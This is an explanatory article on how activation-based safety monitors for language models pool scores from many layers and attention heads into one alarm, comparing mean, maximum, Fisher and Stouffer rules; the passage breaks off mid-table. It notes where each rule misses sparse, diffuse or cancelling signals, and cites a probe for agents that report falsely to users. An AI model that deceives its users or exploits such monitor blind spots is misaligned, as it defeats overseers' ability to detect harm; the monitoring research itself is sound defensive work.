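# Combining signals from many layers and attention heads into one safety alarm

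## From many internal scores to one decision

A large language model computes its answer in many steps of arithmetic, and software can record the intermediate results. Some safety monitors use these records to check for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. They take measurements at many places in the network and compute a separate score for each place. But the operator needs one decision per input, either to raise the alarm or to let the input pass. The *pooling rule* is the function that combines the scores into a single number, and the choice of rule largely determines which kinds of signal the monitor can detect.

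Such monitors are attractive mainly because they cost little. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the bill, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out, whereas these monitors use internal numbers that the monitored model computes anyway. Google has since put monitors of this type into production for Gemini. Measuring at more than one layer may also improve detection. *ForeSight* (2026) reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 73 for a method that draws on many layers of Llama-3.1-8B, against about 60 for single-layer classifiers. The method also selects its features differently, so the extra layers may not account for the whole gap.

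### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the *residual stream*. The stream starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers.

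A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the multilayer perceptron processes each token on its own. The attention part consists of several *heads* running in parallel. Each head computes which earlier tokens matter for the current one and copies some information from them. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' results into one long list and multiplying it by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as each head adding its own contribution to the stream, which is why it makes sense to score heads one at a time.

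For example, the smaller of the two open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

An *activation* is a number or list of numbers that the network computes for a particular input. Activations change with each input, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training. A *component* is a source of activations that the monitor scores separately: a layer, an attention head, a single channel, or a feature extracted by an auxiliary method.

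### How a component gets its score

If the developer has examples of both harmless and harmful inputs, the usual tool is a linear *probe*, a very small classifier. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In the notation of Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, the probe on head $h$ of layer $l$ computes

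$$p_\theta(x_l^h) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle),$$

where $x_l^h$ is the head's activation and $\theta$ the list of weights. Li and colleagues trained one such probe for every head of the model LLaMA-7B. Their data were 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions, and each probe had to tell true answers from false ones.

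Without harmful examples, a developer can still measure how unusual an activation is. The simplest anomaly score is the distance from the average benign activation. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) includes a more elaborate detector, MTK, in its comparison. At every layer, MTK compares the incoming prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts and counts the malicious ones that lie closer to it than its nearest benign neighbours. An isolation forest then combines the counts from all layers into one score, which is high when a few random cuts are enough to separate the prompt from the rest. Although MTK uses malicious reference prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found that the forest responds to any departure from the benign pattern, in either direction.

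A component produces a new activation at every token, so a text of 500 tokens gives 512,000 head scores in the 1,024-head model. The alarm therefore has to pool over tokens as well as over components, and writers cause a lot of confusion by using the same words (mean, maximum, attention) for both. Much of the published work on "aggregation" is about tokens only. Kramár and colleagues take one layer from the middle of the network and compare ways to combine its activations across tokens. The research group EleutherAI compares averaging over tokens, taking the last token, and learning a weight for each token. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tests four rules for pooling over tokens, all on layer 48 of a single model. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by using only the last token. From here on, the main subject is pooling over components, assuming each component already has a single score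 for the text.

### A common scale, and the two error rates

Raw scores from different components are not comparable. One layer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 200 to 900. The remedy is a *benign calibration set*: harmless inputs, kept out of training, that show how each component behaves when nothing is wrong. If a component's scores on that set have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a new score $s$ becomes the *z-score*

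$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},$$

the number of standard deviations above the benign average.

The *p-value* is the probability that a benign input scores at least as high as the input being tested. For a bell-shaped distribution, a z-score of 2.33 corresponds to a p-value of 1%. The developer can also estimate the p-value without assuming any particular distribution, by counting calibration inputs. If $k$ of $n$ calibration inputs score at least as high, then $p = (k+1)/(n+1)$. The number of calibration inputs limits how small this p-value can be. With 200 inputs, it can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studies p-values of this kind.

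Pooling also needs a precise definition of "nothing is wrong", which statisticians call the *global null*. In the work on conformal p-values, it means that a batch of test points contains no outliers. For a monitor, it means that no component carries a warning signal for this input. The alarm tests only that hypothesis, so it does not have to identify which component is responsible.

The alarm's *false-positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that set it off, and its *detection rate* is the share of harmful or anomalous inputs that do. The operator chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the pooled score that only 1% of the calibration set exceeds. The alarm will keep to that rate in use only if the calibration set resembles real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of instructions, the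 rate on prompts from real chatbot users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

### What goes wrong when any component can raise the alarm

The most obvious pooling rule gives each component its own threshold and raises the alarm as soon as one of them crosses. Suppose every threshold sits at the 1% level. A benign input then has a 99% chance of getting past any one layer. If the 32 layers are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is $0.99^{32}$, and the false-positive rate is

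$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275,$$

about 28%. For 1,024 independent heads the same sum gives $1 - 0.99^{1024} \approx 0.99997$. Practically every harmless input sets off the alarm, and on average ten heads are over their limit each time.

Real layers are not independent, because they all draw on the same residual stream. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold with or without independence. With $n$ chances for a false alarm, each of probability $p$, the overall rate is at least $p$ and at most $np$ (or 1, if that is smaller). The paper considers an AI agent whose monitor gets several chances to fire during one task, where a 5% rate grows to 40.1% after ten independent chances, but the same algebra applies to components. If each component has a 1% false-alarm rate, the limits are 1% and 32% for 32 layers, and 1% and 100% for 1,024 heads, a range too wide to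 be useful. The correlation between components determines where in the range a real monitor falls.

The operator can hold the overall false-alarm rate at 1% by raising the individual thresholds. If the scores are independent, each of 32 layers may fire on only 0.031% of benign inputs, and each of 1,024 heads on about 0.001%, or one input in 100,000. On a bell curve, that raises the threshold from a z-score of 2.3 to 3.4 for layers and 4.3 for heads. A signal in a single head must then be far stronger to trigger the alarm, and setting that head's threshold by counting how often benign inputs exceed it takes about 100,000 of them.

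In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions because their standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the same problem in a language model with random weights. The experiment fed 300 film-review sentences to the model and tested many combinations of layer and activation pattern for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment. Some passed the 5% significance level, even though the model had learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these particular findings.

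### Why AUROC is not enough

Papers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how an alarm will behave at a particular threshold.

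Because harmful inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a 5% false-positive rate produces about 50,000 false alarms a day, and a 1% rate still produces about 10,000. The operator catches at most 100 real cases in return. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also notes that even modest false-positive rates can make a safeguard unusable when benign prompts dominate. Kramár and colleagues account for this when choosing a threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

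AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight. A detector that found nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99. Real detectors come close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to spot runs in which an AI agent reported something false to its user. The probe's results are listed below with those of two detectors from Tehabsim and colleagues, both on the model Llama-3, and one from Gao.

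| Detector | AUROC | Detection at a 1% false-positive budget | Detection at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.979 | 18.9% | 100% |
| MTK, averaged over 12 kinds of attack (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, same attacks (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Probe for successful attacks on an agent (Gao) | 0.922 | not reported | 0% |

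The linear probe finds more than twice as many attacks as MTK at the 1% budget, although the probe's AUROC is lower. Anyone choosing by AUROC alone would pick MTK, which is the worse choice for a strict alarm.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Gao's zero means none of 38 cases, at a cautious threshold that also produced no false alarms in the test. The 18.9% is 7 of 37 dishonest runs, but Zhang and colleagues count detections per run and false positives per conversation turn. Runs in their benchmark average 16 turns, so if turns were independent, a 1% false-positive rate per turn would mean a false alarm in roughly 15% of honest runs. The probe therefore probably performs worse than the table suggests.

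Tehabsim and colleagues also show how abruptly detection can change with the threshold. One attack in their set appends an optimised string of text to a harmful request. MTK on Llama-2 has an AUROC of 0.942 against this attack, yet it detects 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The jump occurs because the attack prompts have nearly identical scores, just under the stricter threshold. Because a small shift in threshold can change the result this much, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of AUROC on a logarithmic scale that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Another sound practice is to compare detectors at equal numbers of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with the model's own refusals in this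 way, setting each monitor to flag as many benign prompts as the model refused.

### Sparse and diffuse signals

A square grid can show the 1,024 heads, with one row per layer and each cell shaded by its head's z-score. For a benign input, the grid looks like random noise.

A *sparse* signal is a shift in a few components, usually a strong one. On the grid, three cells have a z-score of 6 and the rest still show only noise. Each of the three exceeds the strict threshold of 4.3, but the average over the whole grid rises by only about 0.018. Chance alone moves the average of 1,024 independent z-scores by about 0.031 in either direction, so a monitor that used only the average would almost certainly miss the signal.

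A *diffuse* signal is a small shift across many components, with no single one standing out. Suppose every head's score rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The number of heads over the 1% level goes from about 10 to about 17, and a threshold of 4.3 will very rarely catch anything. But the average across heads moves by more than six times its normal fluctuation. Correlation between heads would shrink this advantage of averaging, possibly by a lot.

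Trained networks don't have to match either picture neatly. Li and colleagues found that probes on many heads did no better than guessing, while the probe on the best head reached an accuracy of 83.3%. A single probe on all the heads joined together reached 84.4%, so adding the other 1,023 heads improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. The gain could be this small because the signal is sparse, or because many heads carry copies of the same information. The second explanation is plausible because a fair number of other heads also had accurate probes.

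## How the mean, the maximum, Fisher's and Stouffer's rules work

Statisticians developed the classical pooling rules in the first half of the twentieth century to combine the results of separate studies. A monitor can use the same arithmetic to combine signals from its components. Suppose a monitor reads $K = 100$ components and the operator accepts a 1% false-positive rate. Assume that on benign inputs the components' z-scores are independent and follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Real components are correlated, which changes the thresholds, but assuming independence makes the rules easy to compare.

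We will test each rule on two signals. In the sparse case, one component's score rises by 5 and the other 99 behave as usual. In the diffuse case, all 100 scores rise by 0.5. $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back to a z-score.

### The mean and Stouffer's rule

The simplest rule averages the z-scores. On benign inputs the sum of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.233 on 1% of inputs. Stouffer's rule, named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, divides the sum by its own standard deviation:

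$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i .$$

Under the global null, $S$ is again standard normal, so the 1% threshold is 2.33 regardless of the number of components. $S$ is the average multiplied by $\sqrt{K}$, which is the same for every input and doesn't change their ranking, so the mean and Stouffer's rule raise the alarm on exactly the same inputs.

Strictly speaking, Stouffer's rule starts from p-values and converts each one to a normal score, $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$. This equals the original z-score only if the benign scores follow a bell curve. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) prefer to go through p-values because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation standardises the centre and spread of the scores but leaves any lopsidedness, heavy tails or double peaks in place.

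If component $i$ shifts by $\mu_i$, then $S$ shifts by $\sum \mu_i / \sqrt{K}$, and the detection rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum \mu_i}{\sqrt{K}} - 2.33\right).$$

In the diffuse case the shift in $S$ is $100 \times 0.5 / 10 = 5$, and the detection rate is $\Phi(2.67)$, or 99.6%. In the sparse case the shift is $5/10 = 0.5$, and the detection rate is $\Phi(-1.83)$, or about 3%, compared with 1% if the monitor raised alarms at random.

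The rule usually misses the sparse signal because each extra component adds noise. With only the affected component in the pool, the rule detects a shift of 5 in 99.6% of cases. The rate falls to 57% with 3 unaffected components added, 9% with 24, and the 3% above with 99.

A developer who knows something about the components can give them unequal weights. Zhang (2026), in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, a statistics textbook, gives the weighted form of Stouffer's rule as

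$$S_w = \frac{\sum w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}},$$

which is still standard normal under the global null, provided that the weights are fixed in advance. Weights chosen after looking at the input's own scores would break the guarantee. The best weights are proportional to the shifts that the developer expects. This agrees with a result of Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*: the weighted rule is the most powerful one when all components measure the same shift with different precision.

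Suppose the developer suspects ten of the hundred components, weights them equally and ignores the rest. The detection rate rises from 3% to 23% if the sparse signal is among those ten, but drops to 1% if it is elsewhere. Training a linear probe on the component scores carries a similar risk, because future attacks may not resemble past ones.

### The maximum and the Bonferroni threshold

The maximum rule looks only at the highest z-score. Its threshold has to allow for 100 chances of a false alarm, and the standard way to do that is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate $\alpha$ by the number of components:

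$$\text{raise the alarm if } \max_i z_i > \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{K}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $K = 100$, each component may cross its threshold on one benign input in 10,000, so the threshold is 3.72. The overall false-positive rate is then at most $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, whether or not the components are independent.

The correction is hardly overcautious for independent components, despite its reputation, as Zhang points out. The chance that a benign input stays below the threshold on every component is $0.9999^{100}$, so the actual false-positive rate is 0.995%. A threshold of 3.718 instead of 3.719 would give exactly 1%.

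Statisticians also call the maximum rule Tippett's rule, which compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/K$. The decision is the same because the component with the highest z-score has the smallest p-value.

In the sparse case the shifted component crosses with probability $\Phi(5 - 3.72)$, which is 90%. In the diffuse case each component crosses with probability $1 - \Phi(3.72 - 0.5)$, about 0.00064, and the chance that at least one of them does is

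$$1 - (1 - 0.00064)^{100} \approx 0.06.$$

So the maximum detects 90% of the sparse signals and 6% of the diffuse ones, nearly the reverse of the mean.

Components that carry no signal weaken the maximum much less than the mean. Going from 10 components to 1,024 raises the maximum's threshold from 3.09 to 4.27, so the detection rate for a shift of 5 in a single component falls from 97% to 77%.

The maximum is much more sensitive than the mean to the shape of the benign distribution, though. Suppose each score follows an exponential distribution on benign inputs, so that small values are common and large ones trail off slowly. Each score then exceeds its own mean by 3.72 standard deviations about once in 112 inputs, instead of once in 10,000 as it would under a bell curve. With 100 independent components, a developer who sets the maximum rule's threshold by assuming a bell curve gets false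 alarms on 59% of benign inputs. The mean rule's false-positive rate rises only slightly, to 1.4%, because a sum of many independent scores is close to a bell curve even when the individual scores are not.

Counting calibration inputs avoids the assumption, but at this threshold it takes about 10,000 of them. The developer can use far fewer by computing the maximum for each calibration input and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. But if one component has an unusually long tail, it will produce most of the large maxima and in effect set the threshold for the other 99.

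### Fisher's rule

Fisher's rule, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$F = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i .$$

For a benign input, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantity $-2\ln p$ exceeds $x$ exactly when $p$ is below $e^{-x/2}$, which happens with probability $e^{-x/2}$. This is the tail probability of a *chi-squared* distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (A chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom describes the sum of $d$ independent squared standard normal scores, and has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.) When independent chi-squared terms are summed, their degrees of freedom add, so the null distribution of $F$, which sums $K$ such terms, is chi-squared with $2K$ degrees of freedom.

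With 100 components, $F$ averages 200 on benign inputs, with a standard deviation of 20. The 1% threshold is 249.4. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a threshold of 246.5, which is slightly too low because the chi-squared distribution has a longer right tail.

The logarithm is what makes Fisher's rule sensitive to small p-values. Halving a p-value adds 1.39 to $F$ wherever it starts, so going from 0.0002 to 0.0001 counts for as much as going from 0.5 to 0.25. The effect is easier to see in z-scores:

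| z-score | p-value | Contribution to Fisher's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 30.1 |

For large $z$, the contribution to Fisher's sum grows roughly like $z^2$. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and raising it from 4 to 5 adds 9.4. In Stouffer's sum, each step adds 1.

*Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) notes that when two rules disagree, they usually differ in how they rank a pair of similar p-values against a pair with one high and one low. For example, two components might have z-scores of 2 and 2 on one input, and 4 and 0 on another. The sums are equal, so Stouffer's rule gives both inputs the same pooled p-value, 0.23%. Fisher's rule gives 0.44% for the first and 0.02% for the second. The maximum separates them further,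 giving 4.5% and 0.006%.

A component's contribution to $F$ can't fall below zero, which is only 2 less than the benign average. As a result, Owen (2009) points out in *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited*, once some components have pushed Fisher's sum over the threshold, the others can't bring it back down. In Stouffer's sum, by contrast, one sufficiently negative score can cancel any finite amount of evidence. Among 100 components, however, a single one would need a z-score of about 15.6 to set off Fisher's alarm by itself.

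The detection rates need an approximation, because $F$ has no simple distribution once a signal is present. It is a sum of independent terms, so a normal distribution with the right mean and variance comes close. Numerical integration gives these values for a single component:

| Shift | Mean contribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 6.97 |
| 5 | 31.1 | 109.7 |

In the sparse case, $F$ has mean $99 \times 2 + 31.1 = 229.1$ and variance $99 \times 4 + 109.7 = 505.7$, or a standard deviation of 22.5. The threshold of 249.4 is 0.90 standard deviations above that mean, which gives a detection rate of 18%. In the diffuse case, the mean is 306 and the standard deviation is 26.4. The threshold is 2.14 standard deviations below that mean, which gives a detection rate of 98.4%, or nearly 99% after correcting for the long right tail.

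Fisher's rule is almost as good as the mean on the diffuse signal and several times better on the sparse one, where the maximum is much better still. Fisher's rule can lose its advantage over the mean if the developer estimates p-values by counting how many calibration inputs score at least as high. With 200 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so no component can contribute more than $2 \ln 201 = 10.6$. The detection rate for the sparse signal then drops from 18% to under 3%, no better than the mean.

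### Shifts in opposite directions

Adding scores can erase a signal. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example with two independent normal scores. If an unusual input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as for ordinary inputs, so the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold.

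Magesh and colleagues propose testing the scores separately with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a method for testing many hypotheses at once. At a 1% false-positive rate, this procedure detects about 6% of these inputs, compared with 1% for the sum. If both scores rise by 1, the sum detects 18% and the procedure about 11%. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can detect more in such cases, but they object to relying on it when nobody knows in advance how the scores will move.

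Whether cancellation is a fault depends on what a low score means. If each component is a probe trained to recognise harmful requests, a low score is evidence that the request is harmless, and it is reasonable for it to offset a high score elsewhere. An activation that is merely unusual is different. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise each channel of an image classifier by one number, and find that strange images can push it unusually high or unusually low. They therefore use two-sided p-values,

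$$p_i = 2\bigl(1 - \Phi(|z_i|)\bigr)$$

in the normal case, which treat both directions as suspicious.

Squaring has much the same effect. The sum of squared scores, $\sum z_i^2$, is chi-squared with $K$ degrees of freedom under the global null, and with 100 components its 1% threshold is 135.8. Its detection rate depends on the shifts only through $\sum \mu_i^2$. That sum is 25 in both the sparse case ($5^2$) and the diffuse case ($100 \times 0.5^2$), so the rule detects both signals equally often, about 26% of the time. Shifts of opposite sign can't cancel, but the rule detects the diffuse signal far less often than the plain mean, which reaches 99.6% because all the shifts have the same sign. Making the maximum work in both directions reduces its detection rate much less. Its threshold rises from 3.72 to 3.89, and its detection rate on the sparse signal falls from 90% to 87%.

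If the components mostly move together and only the direction is unknown, Karl Pearson's method fixes the problem with less loss of detection power. It runs Fisher's rule once for upward shifts and once for downward shifts, then takes the more extreme result. Statisticians believed for decades that the method was inferior, until Owen rehabilitated it. Giving each run half of the 1% false-alarm budget raises the threshold from 249.4 to 255.3, and the method still detects over 97% of the diffuse signals.

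Owen also calculated detection rates for 16 components, including cases where one shifted in the opposite direction from the rest. A two-directional version of Stouffer's rule had the highest detection rate when all 16 shifted the same way. Reversing one of them lowered that rule's detection rate more than its competitors', and its rate also fell quickly as fewer components shifted. Pearson's method was less affected.

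### The rules side by side

One further signal raises ten components by 2, and another raises 50 components by 1 and lowers 50 others by 1.

| Rule | 1% threshold | One component up by 5 | Ten up by 2 | All up by 0.5 | 50 up by 1, 50 down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (Stouffer) | 2.33 | 3% | 37% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Maximum (Bonferroni) | 3.72 | 90% | 36% | 6% | 15% |
| Fisher, one-sided | 249.4 | 18% | 72% | 99% | 64% |
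| Sum of squares | 135.8 | 26% | 57% | 26% | over 99% |

Every rule except Fisher's is best for at least one of the two original signals and the cancelling signal. Fisher's rule is best at ten components, where it detects about twice as many cases as either the mean or the maximum. It also handles the cancelling signal fairly well, even in its one-sided form, because falling components can lower the sum only a little while rising ones raise it a lot.

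Published simulations show the same pattern. Zhang simulated 500 scores with two-sided p-values and a 5% false-positive rate. When 3 of the scores shifted by 3, the Bonferroni rule detected the change 48% of the time and Fisher's rule 18%. When 250 shifted by 0.5, the Bonferroni rule detected it 10% of the time and Fisher's rule 57%. When 30 shifted by 2, the Bonferroni rule detected it 61% of the time and Fisher's rule 94%.

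The contrast can be starker with more components. *STATS 300C* (Lin, 2025), notes on Emmanuel Candès's Stanford course, gives figures for a million scores at a 5% false-positive rate. When four scores have strong shifts, the maximum detects the signal 94% of the time and the sum of squares 6%. When 2,400 scores shift by 1.1 each, the maximum detects the signal 6% of the time and the sum of squares 66%. In the second case, the highest score probably belongs to a component with no signal, because there are so many such components.

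Stouffer's and Fisher's rules also respond differently to added components that carry no signal. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* describes simulations that start with 2, 4 or 8 p-values from tests with a real effect, then add p-values from tests with none. The two rules were about equally powerful when every test had a real effect. As tests with no effect were added, Stouffer's rule lost power rapidly and Fisher's lost it slowly. This matters when deciding whether to add more layers to a monitor. Haroush and colleagues note that an extra component of a neural network might be the one that carries the signal, but if it isn't, it makes the signal harder to find.

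### Why no rule is best

Birnbaum (1954) proved in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance* that no single method for combining independent tests is optimal in general, and concluded that the choice should depend on the kinds of tests being combined.

In Owen's account, Birnbaum required only that a rule that raises the alarm for some set of p-values also raise it when any of them gets smaller. The mean, the maximum and Fisher's rule all meet this requirement. Birnbaum then showed that every rule that meets it is optimal against some kind of signal, meaning that no other rule with the same false-positive rate detects that signal more often. So a proof that a pooling rule is "optimal" is of little use unless we know which kind of signal it is optimal against.

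Birnbaum's second condition is that if two patterns of scores both fail to raise the alarm, a pattern halfway between them should fail too. For normally distributed scores, if a rule breaks this condition, some other rule does at least as well against every signal. The condition excludes the unanimity rule, which someone might propose to reduce false alarms. That rule raises the alarm only when all components look suspicious. With two components and a 1% false-positive rate, it requires both z-scores to exceed 1.28, so scores of 10 and 0 don't raise the alarm, and neither do 0 and 10, but 5 and 5 do. With 100 components, it detects only about 24% of the diffuse signals, even though one might expect it to do well on them.

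Heard and Rubin-Delanchy turned Birnbaum's result into practical advice by working out which signal each common rule is optimal for. They used the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which states that if the benign and harmful distributions are both known, the best possible test compares how probable the observed scores are under each.

Suppose every score shifts by the same amount $\mu$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

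$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\mu z_i - \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right) = \mu \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{K\mu^2}{2}.$$

The likelihood ratio depends on the scores only through their sum, so Stouffer's rule is the best test for any positive $\mu$. In the example's diffuse case, no rule can beat the mean's 99.6%.

Fisher's rule is optimal when the p-values have density $a\,p^{a-1}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, which concentrates them near zero. The log-ratio is then $K \ln a - (1-a)\sum \ln p_i$, which increases with Fisher's sum. The p-values have this density when each raw score follows an exponential distribution on benign inputs and a harmful input multiplies all the scores by a common factor. As a rule of thumb, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy recommend Fisher's rule for positive quantities that get larger when something is wrong, and Stouffer's for data that are roughly normal. Dadalto and colleagues cite this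 advice when they choose Fisher's rule for anomaly scores from image classifiers. By the same reasoning, Fisher's rule would suit distances from the benign average, while Stouffer's would often suit probe outputs before they are squashed into the range from 0 to 1.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy conclude that taking the maximum, which corresponds to Tippett's method of using the smallest p-value, seems very difficult to justify in practice. They could prove it optimal only for a strange kind of signal, in which one p-value is surprisingly small and all the others are spread evenly between that value and 1, so the others depend on which one is smallest. In their simulations, which combined between 2 and 100 tests with a signal in every one, Tippett's method detected almost nothing in one of the two settings.

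That verdict is too harsh for sparse signals, which those simulations didn't include. If exactly one component shifts by a known amount $\mu$, and each is equally likely to be the one, the best test uses

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(\mu z_i - \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right).$$

Lin describes this as a softened maximum, because for large $\mu$ the highest score makes up nearly all of the sum. So Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are right that the plain maximum isn't exactly optimal for a realistic signal, but it closely approximates a rule that is, and it can be used without knowing $\mu$.

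When the number of components $K$ is fixed and the evidence in each one grows, no rule's pooled p-value shrinks faster than that of Fisher's rule (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022, *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*). Stouffer's rule and the maximum lack this property. For normal scores with upward shifts $\mu_i$, the pooled p-value shrinks roughly like $e^{-E/2}$, where $E$ is $\sum \mu_i^2$ for Fisher's rule, the largest $\mu_i^2$ for the maximum, and $(\sum \mu_i)^2 / K$ for Stouffer's rule. $E$ is never larger for the maximum or Stouffer's rule than for Fisher's.

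The measure is misleading for the 100-component example. In the sparse case, $E$ is 25 for both Fisher's rule and the maximum, but the detection rate is 18% for Fisher's rule and 90% for the maximum. The theory is about evidence that grows without limit, so the noise from the other 99 components eventually stops mattering, but at realistic strengths that noise matters a great deal.

Fang and colleagues' own simulations are a better guide. They used 10 to 80 components and a 1% false-positive rate, and compared Fisher's rule with Stouffer's and with several modified versions of Fisher's that keep only the smaller p-values or give the larger ones less influence. Fisher's original rule did best when more than half of the components carried a signal. Some modified versions were clearly better when fewer than about 30% did. They also tested the rules on real data, searching for genes whose activity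 changes with age across 16 mouse tissues. The original rule found 576 genes and one modified version found 452, with 379 in common. The genes that only the original rule found tended to be associated with age in more tissues.

A developer who doesn't know what the signal will look like can run more than one rule. A rule is admissible if no other rule is at least as good against every signal and better against some. Owen proves that raising the alarm when any of several admissible rules does gives another admissible rule, with a false-positive rate no higher than the sum of the individual rates. In the 100-component example, if the mean and the maximum each get half of the 1% false-positive budget, their thresholds rise to 2.58 and 3.89. Together they detect at least 86% of the sparse signals and 99% of the diffuse ones, so each rule catches signals the other would miss, with a loss of a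 few percentage points.

The loss is larger for fainter signals. If the mean detects a diffuse shift 50% of the time with the full budget, it detects the same shift only 40% of the time with half the budget. The pair is also weak on signals between lone and widespread. When ten components rise by 2, it detects at most 47% of cases, while Fisher's rule alone detects 72%. Fang and colleagues found a similar limit. They recommend combining Fisher's rule with one of its modified versions. Adding the smallest p-value to that combination improved detection of a lone signal but sharply reduced detection of widespread signals.

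## How weak and how rare a signal can be and still be found

Some signals are too faint for any pooling rule to find, and statisticians have worked out where that limit lies for a simple model of a sparse signal. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) traces one of the earliest versions of the problem to radiolocation, where Dobrushin asked how strong a signal must be to be detected when it appears on exactly one of many channels. Ingster and Jin independently derived the general limit, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021). Donoho and Jin then showed in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004) that a single rule can reach the limit even when the signal's rarity and strength are unknown.

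### The detection boundary

The model has $K$ independent components whose z-scores are standard normal on benign inputs. On a harmful input, about $K^{1-\beta}$ of them shift upward by the same amount $\mu$. The exponent $\beta$ measures rarity. All components shift when $\beta = 0$, and only one does when $\beta = 1$. The size of the shift is

$$\mu = \sqrt{2r \ln K}.$$

The quantity $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is roughly the highest score among $K$ benign components, so $r$ measures the shift against the strongest noise. For $\beta$ above 1/2, the smallest detectable $r$ is

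$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Cai and Wu call a signal detectable if some rule's false-positive rate and miss rate both shrink to zero as $K$ grows, which happens when $r$ is above the boundary. If $r$ is below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every rule when $K$ is large, which is no better than raising the alarm at random.

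The maximum obeys the second formula over the whole range from 1/2 to 1, as Donoho and Jin proved. It is therefore optimal only for the rarest signals, those with $\beta$ of at least 3/4. For a model with 1,024 attention heads, the formulas give these shifts, in standard deviations:

| $\beta$ | Heads that shift | Limit for any rule | Needed by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
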